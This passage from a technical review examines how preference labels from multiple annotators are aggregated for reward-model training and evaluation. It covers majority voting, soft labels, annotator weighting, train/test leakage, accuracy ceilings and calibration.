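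Majority voting also wastes labels. In the paper's main case, the variance of the estimated direction falls as 1/K with all the labels but only as 1/√K with majority votes, because a majority vote is informative only when its outcome is uncertain. With many voters, the outcome is uncertain only when the true split is within about 1/√K of even, and only about 1/√K of the items are that close.

These results are for large K, but the effect already appears with three votes. The majority's choice keeps 75% of the votes' information about the reward gap when people are evenly divided, 62% when the true gap is 1, and 17% when it is 3. Clear comparisons lose the most because the occasional dissenting vote distinguishes a 95% preference from a 99% one, and taking the majority usually discards that vote.

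The damage is hard to undo when a team publishes only majority votes. Cheng and colleagues prove that recovering the scale from these labels requires knowing both K and the curve that turns scores into probabilities.

### When voting is the safer choice

The proof that all the labels are better assumes that:

- each item has two possible answers, and annotators choose independently once the item is given;
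- every annotator uses the same linear scoring rule and the same logistic curve;
- the features follow a normal distribution, or at least the part that determines the answer is independent of the rest;
- every annotator labels every item, and there are many items.

The assumption that annotators share a scoring rule is the hardest to accept for preference data, because it allows them to make random errors but not to have different preferences.

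Cheng and colleagues relax the assumption that the true curve is logistic, which may fail if some annotators are more careful than others. The variance of the full-label estimator then depends on the sum of the assumed curve's squared error, which extra labels don't reduce, and the label noise, which shrinks as 1/K. Beyond some point, more labels per item stop helping this estimator. The majority-vote estimator keeps improving at its slower rate of 1/√K, so with enough labels it becomes the better estimator.

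Most preference data has a small number of labels per comparison, K, so this is a weak argument for voting. If the fitted curve is wrong by 5 percentage points and annotators split 75 to 25, the squared error is 0.0025, while the variance of one label is 0.1875. Averaging K labels divides that variance by K, so it falls to the level of the squared error only at 75 labels per comparison. With four labels, the squared error is about 5% of the variance. If the curve were wrong by 10 points, it would be about 21%.

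Voting also loses little information when nearly all items are close to even, as the 75% for three votes suggests. So a majority vote is most defensible when a team has many labels per comparison, wants only a ranking, and has good reason to distrust its model of the annotators.

The experiments agree with the theory, though they are small and use images. On BlueBirds, which has 108 photographs of two similar species with 39 labels each, a classifier trained on all the labels was more accurate and better calibrated than one trained on majority votes. On the full CIFAR-10H dataset, which has about 50 labels for each of 10,000 images, the two methods barely differed because the annotators were unanimous on more than 80% of the images. Keeping all the labels helped on the 441 images where at most 90% of the annotators agreed. Preference data contain much more disagreement than CIFAR-10H, so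 keeping all the labels should matter more for reward modelling. However, both experiments fitted simple classifiers to fixed image features rather than fine-tuning a language model.

### Keeping only unanimous comparisons

Some teams discard comparisons on which annotators disagree. With four annotators, requiring unanimity keeps 81% of the comparisons on which people split 95 to 5, but only 32% of those at 75 to 25 and 13% of those at 55 to 45. The reward model then learns mostly from easy cases, and the few close comparisons that remain have the same unanimous labels as the easy ones.

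HelpSteer2-Preference uses nearly the same rule, though it doesn't name it. Its six grades run from −3 (first response much better) to 3, with no zero. For each comparison, Wang and colleagues took the three most similar grades and rounded their average to a whole number. They removed the 10% of comparisons where those three grades were more than two points apart, and then the 22% of the remainder where the average rounded to zero. That left 7,118 comparisons, roughly 70% of the original set.

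Together, these steps remove every comparison on which the three selected annotators disagree about the winner. Three grades that favour different responses but lie within two points of each other can only be −1s and 1s, and their average of ±1/3 rounds to zero. A fourth or fifth annotator may still have disagreed. Grades of −3, −3, 1, 1 and 1 would enter the training data as a slight preference for the second response, although two of the five people thought the first was much better.

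Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, rose from 0.49 for the raw grades to 0.84 after the first filter and 0.88 after the second. Selecting the most similar labels raises agreement whatever their quality, although Wang and colleagues take the rise as a sign of reliable data. For example, if five people each tossed a coin to choose between two responses, at least three would make the same choice, so the three most similar labels would always agree.

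A unanimity rule also assumes that disagreement is a property of the comparison. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) question this in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*. They had 33 graduate students judge 720 comparisons, with two annotators for each. The students both rated the responses one at a time and compared them directly. Large disagreements mostly occurred on different items in the two formats. The overlap was 25%, and the sizes of the disagreements had a correlation of only 0.2.

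They conclude that disagreement depends more on the task and the annotators than on the item. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because two labels are a very noisy measure of how contested an item is. Even if both rounds had used the same format, the large disagreements might have fallen on different items. Whether the cause is noise or the task and annotators, the filter would discard different comparisons after a second round of labelling.

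### Weighting annotators by reliability

Majority voting gives a careful expert and someone who clicks at random one vote each. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate how reliable each annotator is without knowing the right answers:

1. Start with the majority vote as a guess at each answer.
2. Estimate each annotator's error rates by comparing their labels with the current guesses.
3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to annotators with low error rates.
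4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Suppose annotator j is right with probability q_j whichever answer is correct, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. A vote for A from this annotator then adds ln(q_j/(1 − q_j)) to the log-odds that A is right. If an annotator with 90% accuracy chooses A and two with 60% accuracy choose B, the log-odds are 2.20 − 0.41 − 0.41 = 1.39. This gives A an 80% chance of being right, even though B has the majority.

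The full method estimates separate error rates for each correct answer, which helps correct for order effects. Take an annotator who picks the first response 90% of the time when it is better, but picks the second only 70% of the time when that one is better. Choosing the first response then adds ln(0.9/0.3) = 1.10 to the log-odds that it is better, while choosing the second adds ln(0.7/0.1) = 1.95 to the log-odds that the second is better. Choosing the second counts for more because it goes against the annotator's habit. The team has to define the error rates by display position for this to work, which is another reason to store that position.

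Assuming that every comparison has one right answer is dangerous because it can erase minority preferences. Suppose that 75% of annotators always prefer concise responses and 25% always prefer detailed ones, that length decides half of the comparisons, and that everybody agrees on the rest. The minority then matches the consensus on 50% of comparisons, the same rate as someone who clicks at random. The method would give these annotators a weight of about zero, which would effectively remove their preferences from the training data.

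A soft label based on vote share estimates the fraction of people who prefer A, while Dawid and Skene's method estimates the probability that A is the right answer. If people split 60 to 40 in favour of A, the vote share settles at 0.6 as more labels arrive, but the method's probability goes to 1. A reward model trained on these probabilities will therefore exaggerate reward gaps, much as one trained on majority votes does.

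Cheng and colleagues suggest a way to use reliability without replacing the labels. Each annotator gets a number α_j, and the model becomes

P(annotator j chooses A) = σ(α_j × (r(A) − r(B))).

An annotator with an α_j of zero clicks at random, and one with a large α_j almost always picks the response with the higher reward. The team fixes the average α_j at 1 to keep the scale of the rewards defined, then trains on the individual labels with the α_j values in the loss. If the estimates of α_j are consistent, the variance falls as 1/K again. With about 184 labels per worker, MultiPref should have enough data for rough estimates. However, the model assumes that everyone ranks the responses the same way, so it would also give a low α_j to people with minority tastes.

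In a simulation with image labels, a classifier trained on answers estimated with Dawid and Skene's model beat one trained on majority votes. Training on the model's probabilities worked better than training on its single best answers, and training on all the individual labels worked best. That last result is unsurprising, because the simulated labels followed the fitted model exactly. The simulated annotators in each run also seem to have been equally accurate, so the test provides little evidence about finding unreliable ones.

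### Graded labels as soft labels

A single annotator can also provide something like a soft label by choosing a grade such as "slightly better". Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, convert these grades to numbers between 0 and 1 and train on them with the soft-label loss. A tie becomes 0.5, so it needs no separate tie model.

Their theory mainly assumes that the labels are unbiased, meaning that for every comparison the average label equals the share of the population that prefers A. If 80% prefer A, a three-level scale meets this condition when 60% of annotators choose "A" and 40% choose "same". A vote share meets it automatically when the annotators are drawn at random from the population. A majority vote breaks it, because when 75% of the population prefers A, the majority of three random annotators will choose A 84% of the time.

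Under this assumption, finer and coarser labels have the same expected loss, so they lead to the same reward model with unlimited data but can lead to different ones with limited data. Liu and colleagues prove that finer labels never increase the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random noise. Lower complexity gives a tighter guarantee about performance on new data. Single binary labels have the highest complexity and the exact population share has the lowest, with every other unbiased scale in between.

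The theorem also covers repeated annotation. Picking one of K votes at random gives a binary label whose average is the vote share, so the vote share has a complexity no higher than the single vote. But the theorem only compares datasets with the same number of comparisons, so it doesn't establish whether a team should collect more votes per comparison when that means labelling fewer comparisons.

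To test the theory, Liu and colleagues simulated labels with a 27-billion-parameter reward model and trained two smaller models on them, with five runs each. They drew the binary labels at random from the large model's probabilities. The three-level scale used 0, 0.5 and 1, and the five-level scale added 0.2 and 0.8. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench.

| Label | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
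| 2 levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| 3 levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| 5 levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from the middle level, and the two extra levels added little. On held-out comparisons from the training distribution, all the scales were within about half a point of each other.

The simulated labels were unbiased by design, so the simulation can't show whether human grades are unbiased. Nobody knows whether one person's "slightly better" means that 75% or 80% of people would agree. Liu and colleagues propose defining the grades this way in the annotation guidelines, but annotators would then have to predict other people's choices instead of reporting their own. The large reward model also ranked first on RewardBench at the time, so the finer labels may have helped partly by passing on more of its knowledge.

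A second experiment varied the share of ties among 32,768 comparisons. RewardBench accuracy didn't improve steadily with more ties, although the paper reports that ties improve learning. Llama's accuracy was 76.6% without ties and between 75.5% and 77.5% with 25% to 75% ties. Ties more clearly reduced overconfidence. Gemma's loss, measured against the large model's probabilities, fell from 6.48 without ties to 0.60 with 25% ties. Guessing 50% every time would give a loss of 0.69. As the derivation above predicts, the loss on a tie is lowest when the reward gap is zero, while the loss on a comparison labelled only with a winner keeps falling as the gap widens. Both models failed when trained only on ties, because giving every response the same reward fits such data perfectly.

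Wang and colleagues use the grades as weights instead of targets. Their scaled Bradley-Terry loss multiplies the usual loss by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", which is equivalent to repeating each row that many times. On RewardBench, it scored 92.7, against 91.5 for the ordinary loss. When both started from a model trained on helpfulness ratings, they scored 93.7 and 92.7 respectively. The weights give stronger preferences more influence on training, but they leave the target at 1, so even a "slightly better" comparison has no finite optimal reward gap. A soft label would specify how large that gap should be.

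### Agreement as a measure of strength

*ResponseRank* uses agreement in a less direct way. It assumes only that people agree more when the preference is stronger, and trains the model to put comparisons in that order. Take two comparisons, one with votes of 4–0 and a reward gap of d₁ in favour of the winner, and the other with votes of 3–1 and a gap of d₂. The loss is

−log[e^d₁/(e^d₁ + e^d₂ + 1)] − log[e^d₂/(e^d₂ + 1)].

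The first term pushes d₁ above both zero and d₂. The second is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss for the 3–1 comparison. If the group has only one comparison, the method reduces to Bradley-Terry.

On MultiPref, ranking by agreement raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary Bradley-Terry, averaged over 30 runs. Ranking by annotators' stated preference strength added 0.6 points, which could be chance (p = 0.41), and ranking by response time didn't help. Even random rankings beat the three-epoch Bradley-Terry model on held-out MultiPref comparisons, though not on RewardBench 2. Some of the improvement on MultiPref therefore comes from the loss regularizing the model rather than from information about strength.

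The paper also reports that the method matches the Bradley-Terry model's final RewardBench 2 score with about 30% fewer comparisons. However, it used about 2.8 times as many labels, because measuring agreement took four labels per comparison and the Bradley-Terry model used one. For a team that already has the labels, it would be more useful to know whether the ranking beats a soft label made from the same four votes, but the reported MultiPref comparison doesn't include that baseline.

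### What a single reward loses

A soft label records that people disagree, but a scalar reward model represents the disagreement only as a smaller difference between the two answers' rewards. If 60% of people want concise answers and 40% want detailed ones, the model learns the same difference as it would if everyone slightly preferred concise answers. Best-of-N sampling then chooses the concise answer whenever both kinds are available, even for the 40% who want a detailed one.

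The loss can be greater when a compromise exists. For example, if there is also a medium-length answer that everyone ranks second, concise beats medium 60 to 40, medium beats detailed 60 to 40, and concise beats detailed 60 to 40. If all three pairs are equally common, the Bradley-Terry rewards are 0.27, 0 and −0.27. A policy that maximises reward gives the concise answer, which 40% of people rank last, although nobody ranks the medium answer last. This happens even with correct labels and a correct fit, because the reward cannot represent that the people who dislike the concise answer are the same ones who like the detailed answer.

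*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* uses several weighted reward functions instead. The set is pairwise calibrated if, on every comparison, the total weight of the rewards that score A higher equals the share of people who prefer A. In the example, a reward with weight 0.6 that favours concise answers and one with weight 0.4 that favours detailed answers would be enough.

A small set of reward models can be close to calibrated even for a diverse population. If a team could copy the preferences of k people drawn at random, the squared error of the predicted share would average at most 1/(4k). For 25 people, that is at most 0.01, or a typical error of 10 percentage points. The paper proves that sets of this order of size always exist, but that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt. Its practical method therefore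 trains one reward model on the vote shares, trains the next on the remaining errors, and recalculates the models' weights after each addition.

Vote shares alone can't identify the real groups. Suppose half of people like long answers and half like jokes. These could be the same people or entirely different people, and the vote shares would be the same. The method looks for any set of rewards that reproduces the shares, so the rewards it finds may not match anyone's actual preferences. A team with annotator identities, as in MultiPref, could check which tastes go together, but it can't do this if it stores only soft labels.

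The researchers trained eight reward models on each of four datasets. Sets of just two to four models predicted held-out vote shares better than any single reward that always sides with one response. This is easy to achieve on some of the datasets. If a share p of annotators chose the majority's answer, the best such single reward has a squared error of (1 − p)². A reward function and its opposite, each with a weight of one half, predict 50% for every comparison. This pair is useless, but its squared error is (p − 0.5)², which is lower on average than the single reward's whenever the average p is below 75%. The average was 63% on MultiPref and 74% on HelpSteer2. (Four coin tosses would average 69%, so the study probably counted ties or slight preferences as partial votes on MultiPref.) The result means more on the Reddit summaries, where the average was 84%, but the reward models there were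 also the most alike.

How much people gain depends on how the developer uses the set. The paper suggests showing the user several answers, letting the user choose a reward function, or picking one at random according to the weights. Random choice reproduces the population's diversity, but it can serve individuals worse than a single reward. In the 60 to 40 example, people get the kind of answer they prefer 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), compared with 60% if everyone gets the concise one. The other two options avoid this because the user makes the final choice.

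The method also treats every split vote as a difference in taste. If everyone prefers A but each label is wrong 20% of the time, a calibrated set of rewards will give 20% of its weight to rewards that score the worse response higher. Some users will then get a model trained on a reward that fits other people's labelling mistakes. A team should therefore use repeated judgements to check how much of the disagreement is noise before it fits several rewards.

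## Building a test set that can judge the model

A reward model can learn the right preferences from noisy labels, because errors on different comparisons partly cancel. But a test scores the model against the labels, so label errors lower its score even when it is right. If 25% of test labels are wrong at random, a model that picks the better response 90% of the time scores 70% and one that does so 80% of the time scores 65%, so the noise halves the gap between them from 10 points to 5.

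### Splitting by prompt

If a dataset has one row per label, a random split of the rows can put some labels for a comparison in the training set and others in the test set. Suppose four annotators judge each comparison, each picks the better response 75% of the time, and 80% of the rows go into training. About 99% of test rows then have at least one other label for the same comparison in the training set. A model that memorises those votes and repeats the majority would score about 65% on the test but 50% on new comparisons.

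In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a frozen language model's internal states, to pick the response that people preferred. The data for one probe contained two rows per comparison: the difference between the two responses' states, and the same difference with its sign and label reversed. The probe scored 84.5% when the rows were split at random and about 61% when both rows of each comparison were kept on the same side of the split, though the second test also used far more data. Full reward models have many more parameters than these probes, so they can memorise at least as easily.

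Leakage can also lower a score. A second probe classified single responses as chosen or rejected, and 74% of its test responses had their partner in the training set. The partner shared the conversation but had the opposite label, so the probe tended to mislabel the test response, and its accuracy was only 21.75%.

If a prompt has more than two responses, splitting the data by comparison can put the same response in both the training and test sets. For example, a model trained on A beating B and B beating C has already trained on both texts in a test comparison of A with C. The team should therefore assign each prompt and its near-duplicates, with all their comparisons, to either the training set or the test set, and check that no prompt appears in both. If the model has to predict the preferences of people outside the original annotator pool, some annotators should also appear only in the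 test set.

Splitting the data into training and test sets cannot undo the base model's exposure to test data in pretraining. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports base models that answered one benchmark question and then wrote out other questions from the same test set, with their correct answers. Those were general benchmarks, but a public preference test set could leak the same way, which is a reason to keep some test prompts private.

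### The accuracy ceiling

Suppose that 70% of people prefer A, and the test label comes from one person chosen at random. A model that picks A matches the label 70% of the time. No model can do better unless it knows something about the annotator. If the test label is a majority vote instead, the same model scores higher:

| Test label | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person's choice | 70% |
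| Majority of 3 | 78% |
| Majority of 5 | 84% |
| Majority of 9 | 90% |

Accuracy in the first row measures how well the model predicts one person's choice. With enough voters, accuracy against the majority measures how often the model picks the response most people prefer. A model that always picks that response can still score 70% at predicting one person's choice, so accuracies from test sets with different kinds of labels aren't comparable.

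The highest accuracy a model can expect on a test set with single labels is the average share of people who prefer the more popular response in each pair. Estimating this ceiling from a few votes per pair gives too high a figure. If five annotators choose at random, the majority still holds 69% of the votes on average, although the true ceiling is 50%. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) studies a related bias in emotion labels.

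Agreement between two randomly chosen annotators avoids this problem. If they agree on a share a of comparisons, the ceiling lies between

a and (1 + √(2a − 1))/2.

The ceiling is at its lower limit when people are unanimous on some comparisons and evenly divided on the rest, and at its upper limit when they split in the same proportion on every comparison. If agreement is 62.5%, the ceiling is therefore between 62.5% and 75%.

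In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had five professional designers compare each pair of AI-generated graphic designs, and reported two ceilings for predicting their preferences. The first, 74.1%, is meant to be the accuracy of one designer in predicting the majority of the other four. But the formula used is the share of designers on the majority side, which counts the designer's own vote. On a 3–2 split, no designer agrees with a majority of the other four, because those four are either tied or 3–1 against. The published shares of 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2 splits give an accuracy of about 60%, counting ties as half. Zhu and colleagues describe a small model with 61.1% accuracy as approaching the 74.1% ceiling, but it seems to predict the panel about as well as one designer predicts the others.

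Their second ceiling, 76.7%, assumes perfect accuracy on 5–0 and 4–1 splits and guessing on 3–2 splits. They call any accuracy above 78% suspect. However, if 70% of designers preferred the same response on every comparison, 17% of the panels would split 5–0, 39% would split 4–1 and 44% would split 3–2, which is close to the reported 17%, 36% and 47%. A model that always picked the response most designers preferred would then match 84% of the panel majorities. A score above 78% is therefore a good reason to look for leakage but doesn't prove it.

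### Calibration in both orientations

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into bins, takes the gap between the average prediction and the observed rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its bin.

Preference files cause a problem here because they usually list the chosen response first. Take 100 comparisons in which a model gives one response a 70% chance, and people choose that response in 70 of them. The model is perfectly calibrated, but the result depends on which rows enter the bins:

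| Rows in the bins | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response first only (70 rows) | 70% | 100% |
| Chosen response first only (30 rows) | 30% | 100% |
| Both orientations (100 rows) | 70% | 70% |
| Both orientations (100 rows) | 30% | 30% |

The calibration error is 42 percentage points when each comparison appears in one orientation and zero when it appears in both. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a flipped copy of every comparison, with the opposite label, before binning the predictions. The copies add no information, so confidence intervals should still use a sample size of 100 comparisons.

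A model that reads both responses together has to run again on the flipped copies, with the responses swapped. In Kirin's work, an evaluator of this kind scored 94.9% when the preferred response always came first and 19.2% when it always came second. Its accuracy after averaging the two orders was 64.7%, which is a different measure from consistent accuracy.

The tests in *RewardUQ* use RewardBench, which has one reference answer per comparison. A model that correctly predicts a 70–30 split would look underconfident on such a benchmark if the reference answer were always the majority's choice. To test calibration against people's preferences, a team needs individual votes or vote shares.

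### What repeated labels add

Good calibration in bins doesn't show that the predictions for individual comparisons are right. In both populations from the earlier example, the longer response wins 60% of the time, but the first population splits 60–40 on every comparison, while the second is always unanimous. A model that always gives the longer response a 60% chance of winning is calibrated for both populations, yet it is wrong about every comparison in the second.

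Repeated labels can reveal this. If a model predicts q, the true share is p, and s is the share among K independent votes, then

average of (s − q)² = (p − q)² + p(1 − p)/K.

The last term is sampling noise, which even a perfect model cannot avoid. It is at most 1/(4K), the same bound that *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* uses for a random sample of annotators. With four votes per comparison, it can reach 0.0625. If each comparison has at least two votes, a team can estimate the noise by averaging s(1 − s)/(K − 1) over the test set, then subtract it from the average squared error. The remainder is about zero for the first population and 0.24 for the second.

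Test sets can also measure how well a model identifies contested comparisons. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues score this separately from accuracy. For scalar reward models, they treat a small reward gap as a prediction of disagreement. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen contested comparison has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen uncontested one.

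### More comparisons or more raters

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, asked how to divide a fixed test budget between the number of items N and the responses per item K. They simulated human ratings and two models, using statistics from datasets of toxic and offensive comments. One model's outputs followed the same distribution as the human ratings, and the other's were slightly distorted. They then varied N and K and calculated how strongly a significance test favoured the better model.

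Whether it was better to collect more items or more responses per item depended on the metric. Mean absolute error measures the gap between the model's average rating and the human average on each item. With this metric, fewer items with more responses each gave stronger evidence, and in some settings as many as 100 responses per item still helped. A metric that compares whole distributions of ratings gave the same result. Counting the items on which each model came closer to the human average favoured more items instead.

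K was also the number of outputs from the models, so raising it averaged out randomness in the models as well as in the people. A scalar reward model gives the same score every time, so a higher K would help less.

This simulation treated the ratings of different items as independent. In practice, the same person rates many items, and a lenient rater is lenient on all of them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) resampled real ratings in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, keeping each rater's ratings together across items. The table gives the smallest budget that produced a significant result and the number of ratings per item that worked best at that budget.

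| Dataset and metric | Raters drawn separately for each item | Raters kept across items |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, absolute error | 1,000 ratings, K = 40 | 1,000 ratings, K = 100 |
| Toxicity, absolute error | 500 ratings, K = 9 | 1,000 ratings, K = 20 |
| DICES, accuracy | 5,000 ratings, K = 40 | 5,000 ratings, K = 40 |
| Toxicity, accuracy | 500 ratings, K = 1 | 2,500 ratings, K = 1 |

For Toxicity, the resampling kept raters together within batches of 20 comments. Modelling the raters raised the required K for absolute error and the required budget for Toxicity. The values of K are approximate, since the study tested every value up to 10 but then only multiples of 20 from 20 to 100.

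Averaging out annotators' leanings requires more annotators, not just more items. In DICES, every rater judged every conversation, so adding raters meant raising K, the number of labels per conversation. A preference test set can instead divide the comparisons among 200 annotators, with only one or two labels on each.

The recommendation to use few items also depends on how the weaker model fails. With 1,000 ratings and K = 100, the DICES test contains ten conversations. This was enough because the simulation altered the weaker model's responses at random, which made it slightly worse on every kind of conversation. Real reward models may differ mainly on mathematics or on long answers, and ten prompts could easily miss that difference.

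### Why the advice differs from the advice for training

The argument for labelling more training comparisons once each was that a reward model averages over its examples. Homan and colleagues note that Lin, Mausam and Weld gave similar advice for training data in 2014. Only some test metrics average over noise in the same way. Suppose people split evenly on every comparison, and one model correctly predicts 50% while another predicts 60%.

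| Votes per comparison | Absolute error, 50% model | Absolute error, 60% model | Squared error, 50% model | Squared error, 60% model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.2500 | 0.2600 |
| 4 | 0.188 | 0.225 | 0.0625 | 0.0725 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.0100 |

With single labels, absolute error cannot distinguish the models, however many comparisons the test contains. The difference in squared error is 0.01 for any K, because it is a linear function of the vote share and noise in the votes averages out across comparisons. The same is true of log loss and of accuracy against individual labels. If annotators are independent and new comparisons cost nothing extra, one label per comparison therefore measures the difference between two models most precisely, as in training. The advice to collect several labels per comparison comes from metrics that need an accurate vote share for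 each one.

A test set still needs some repeated labels, to estimate the ceiling and to subtract sampling noise. Prompts may also be scarcer than in training, because the team has to keep them out of the training set and check them carefully. According to Zhu and colleagues, HPSv2, a dataset of preferences between generated images, has one annotator per training comparison but ten per test prompt. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) tests calibration on 1,000 prompts, each with ten labels from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the labels measure how much one model's answers vary, not how much people disagree.

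A reasonable design is to label most test comparisons once or twice, spreading the work across many annotators, and to label a random subset ten times or more. Confidence intervals should come from resampling annotators as well as prompts.

### Whose preferences the test measures

The choice of annotators can change the labels without changing the ranking of models. *Whose Gold?*, by Jha, compares expert and crowdworker labels in MultiPref, where two experts and two crowdworkers judged each comparison. On the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers, the experts' label differed from the crowdworkers' on 23.6%. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2%, and the other differences involved ties. Yet both sets of labels ranked the six chatbots in MultiPref identically. The rankings also matched for the six models in the human judgements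 for MT-Bench, another chatbot benchmark, where benchmark authors and recruited experts chose opposite winners on 8.5% of comparisons.

The ranking was stable partly by luck, since changing the pool moved each chatbot's win rate by about 2 percentage points and the two closest chatbots were only 0.8 points apart. When Jha resampled the comparisons, at least one chatbot changed place 28% of the time. Extrapolating to larger rankings, Jha estimated that the chance of this would be 86% with ten models and 99.97% with twenty. These estimates assume evenly spaced models and independent, normally distributed shifts.

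It is less clear that the item-level differences come from the pools. If every annotator in both pools chose the same response 80% of the time, with no ties, two unanimous pairs of annotators would still choose opposite winners 11% of the time. Jha does not report how often two pairs from a mixed pool disagree. Shuffling the expert and crowdworker labels within each comparison would give this rate and show how much of the 9.2% is ordinary variation between people.

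Three AI judges also agreed with the crowdworkers' majority more often than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 points. Whatever the cause, anyone who reports that a judge or reward model "agrees with humans" 70% of the time should specify which group of people it was compared with.

The rule for combining votes mattered even more than the pool. Of all 10,461 comparisons, between 2.5% and 29.8% had opposite winners, depending on how Jha resolved split votes. A hypothetical rule that put A ahead of a tie and a tie ahead of B moved four of the six chatbots.

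### What a dataset should publish

Other researchers can repeat these checks only if the release includes:

- **Display order:** which response each annotator saw first, stored with every label.
- **Raw labels:** every vote and grade, before any filtering or averaging.
- **Annotator identifiers:** a persistent pseudonym for each person, and the pool they came from. Jha had to exclude HelpSteer2 because the version examined had only aggregated scores and no annotator identities.
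- **Ties:** kept as their own category. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), a study of reward models, removes comparisons with equal scores before both training and testing, and readers can check the effect of such a choice only if the original data include them.
- **K:** the number of labels for each comparison, not just the average.
- **The aggregation rule:** how votes became the published label, including what happened to split votes.
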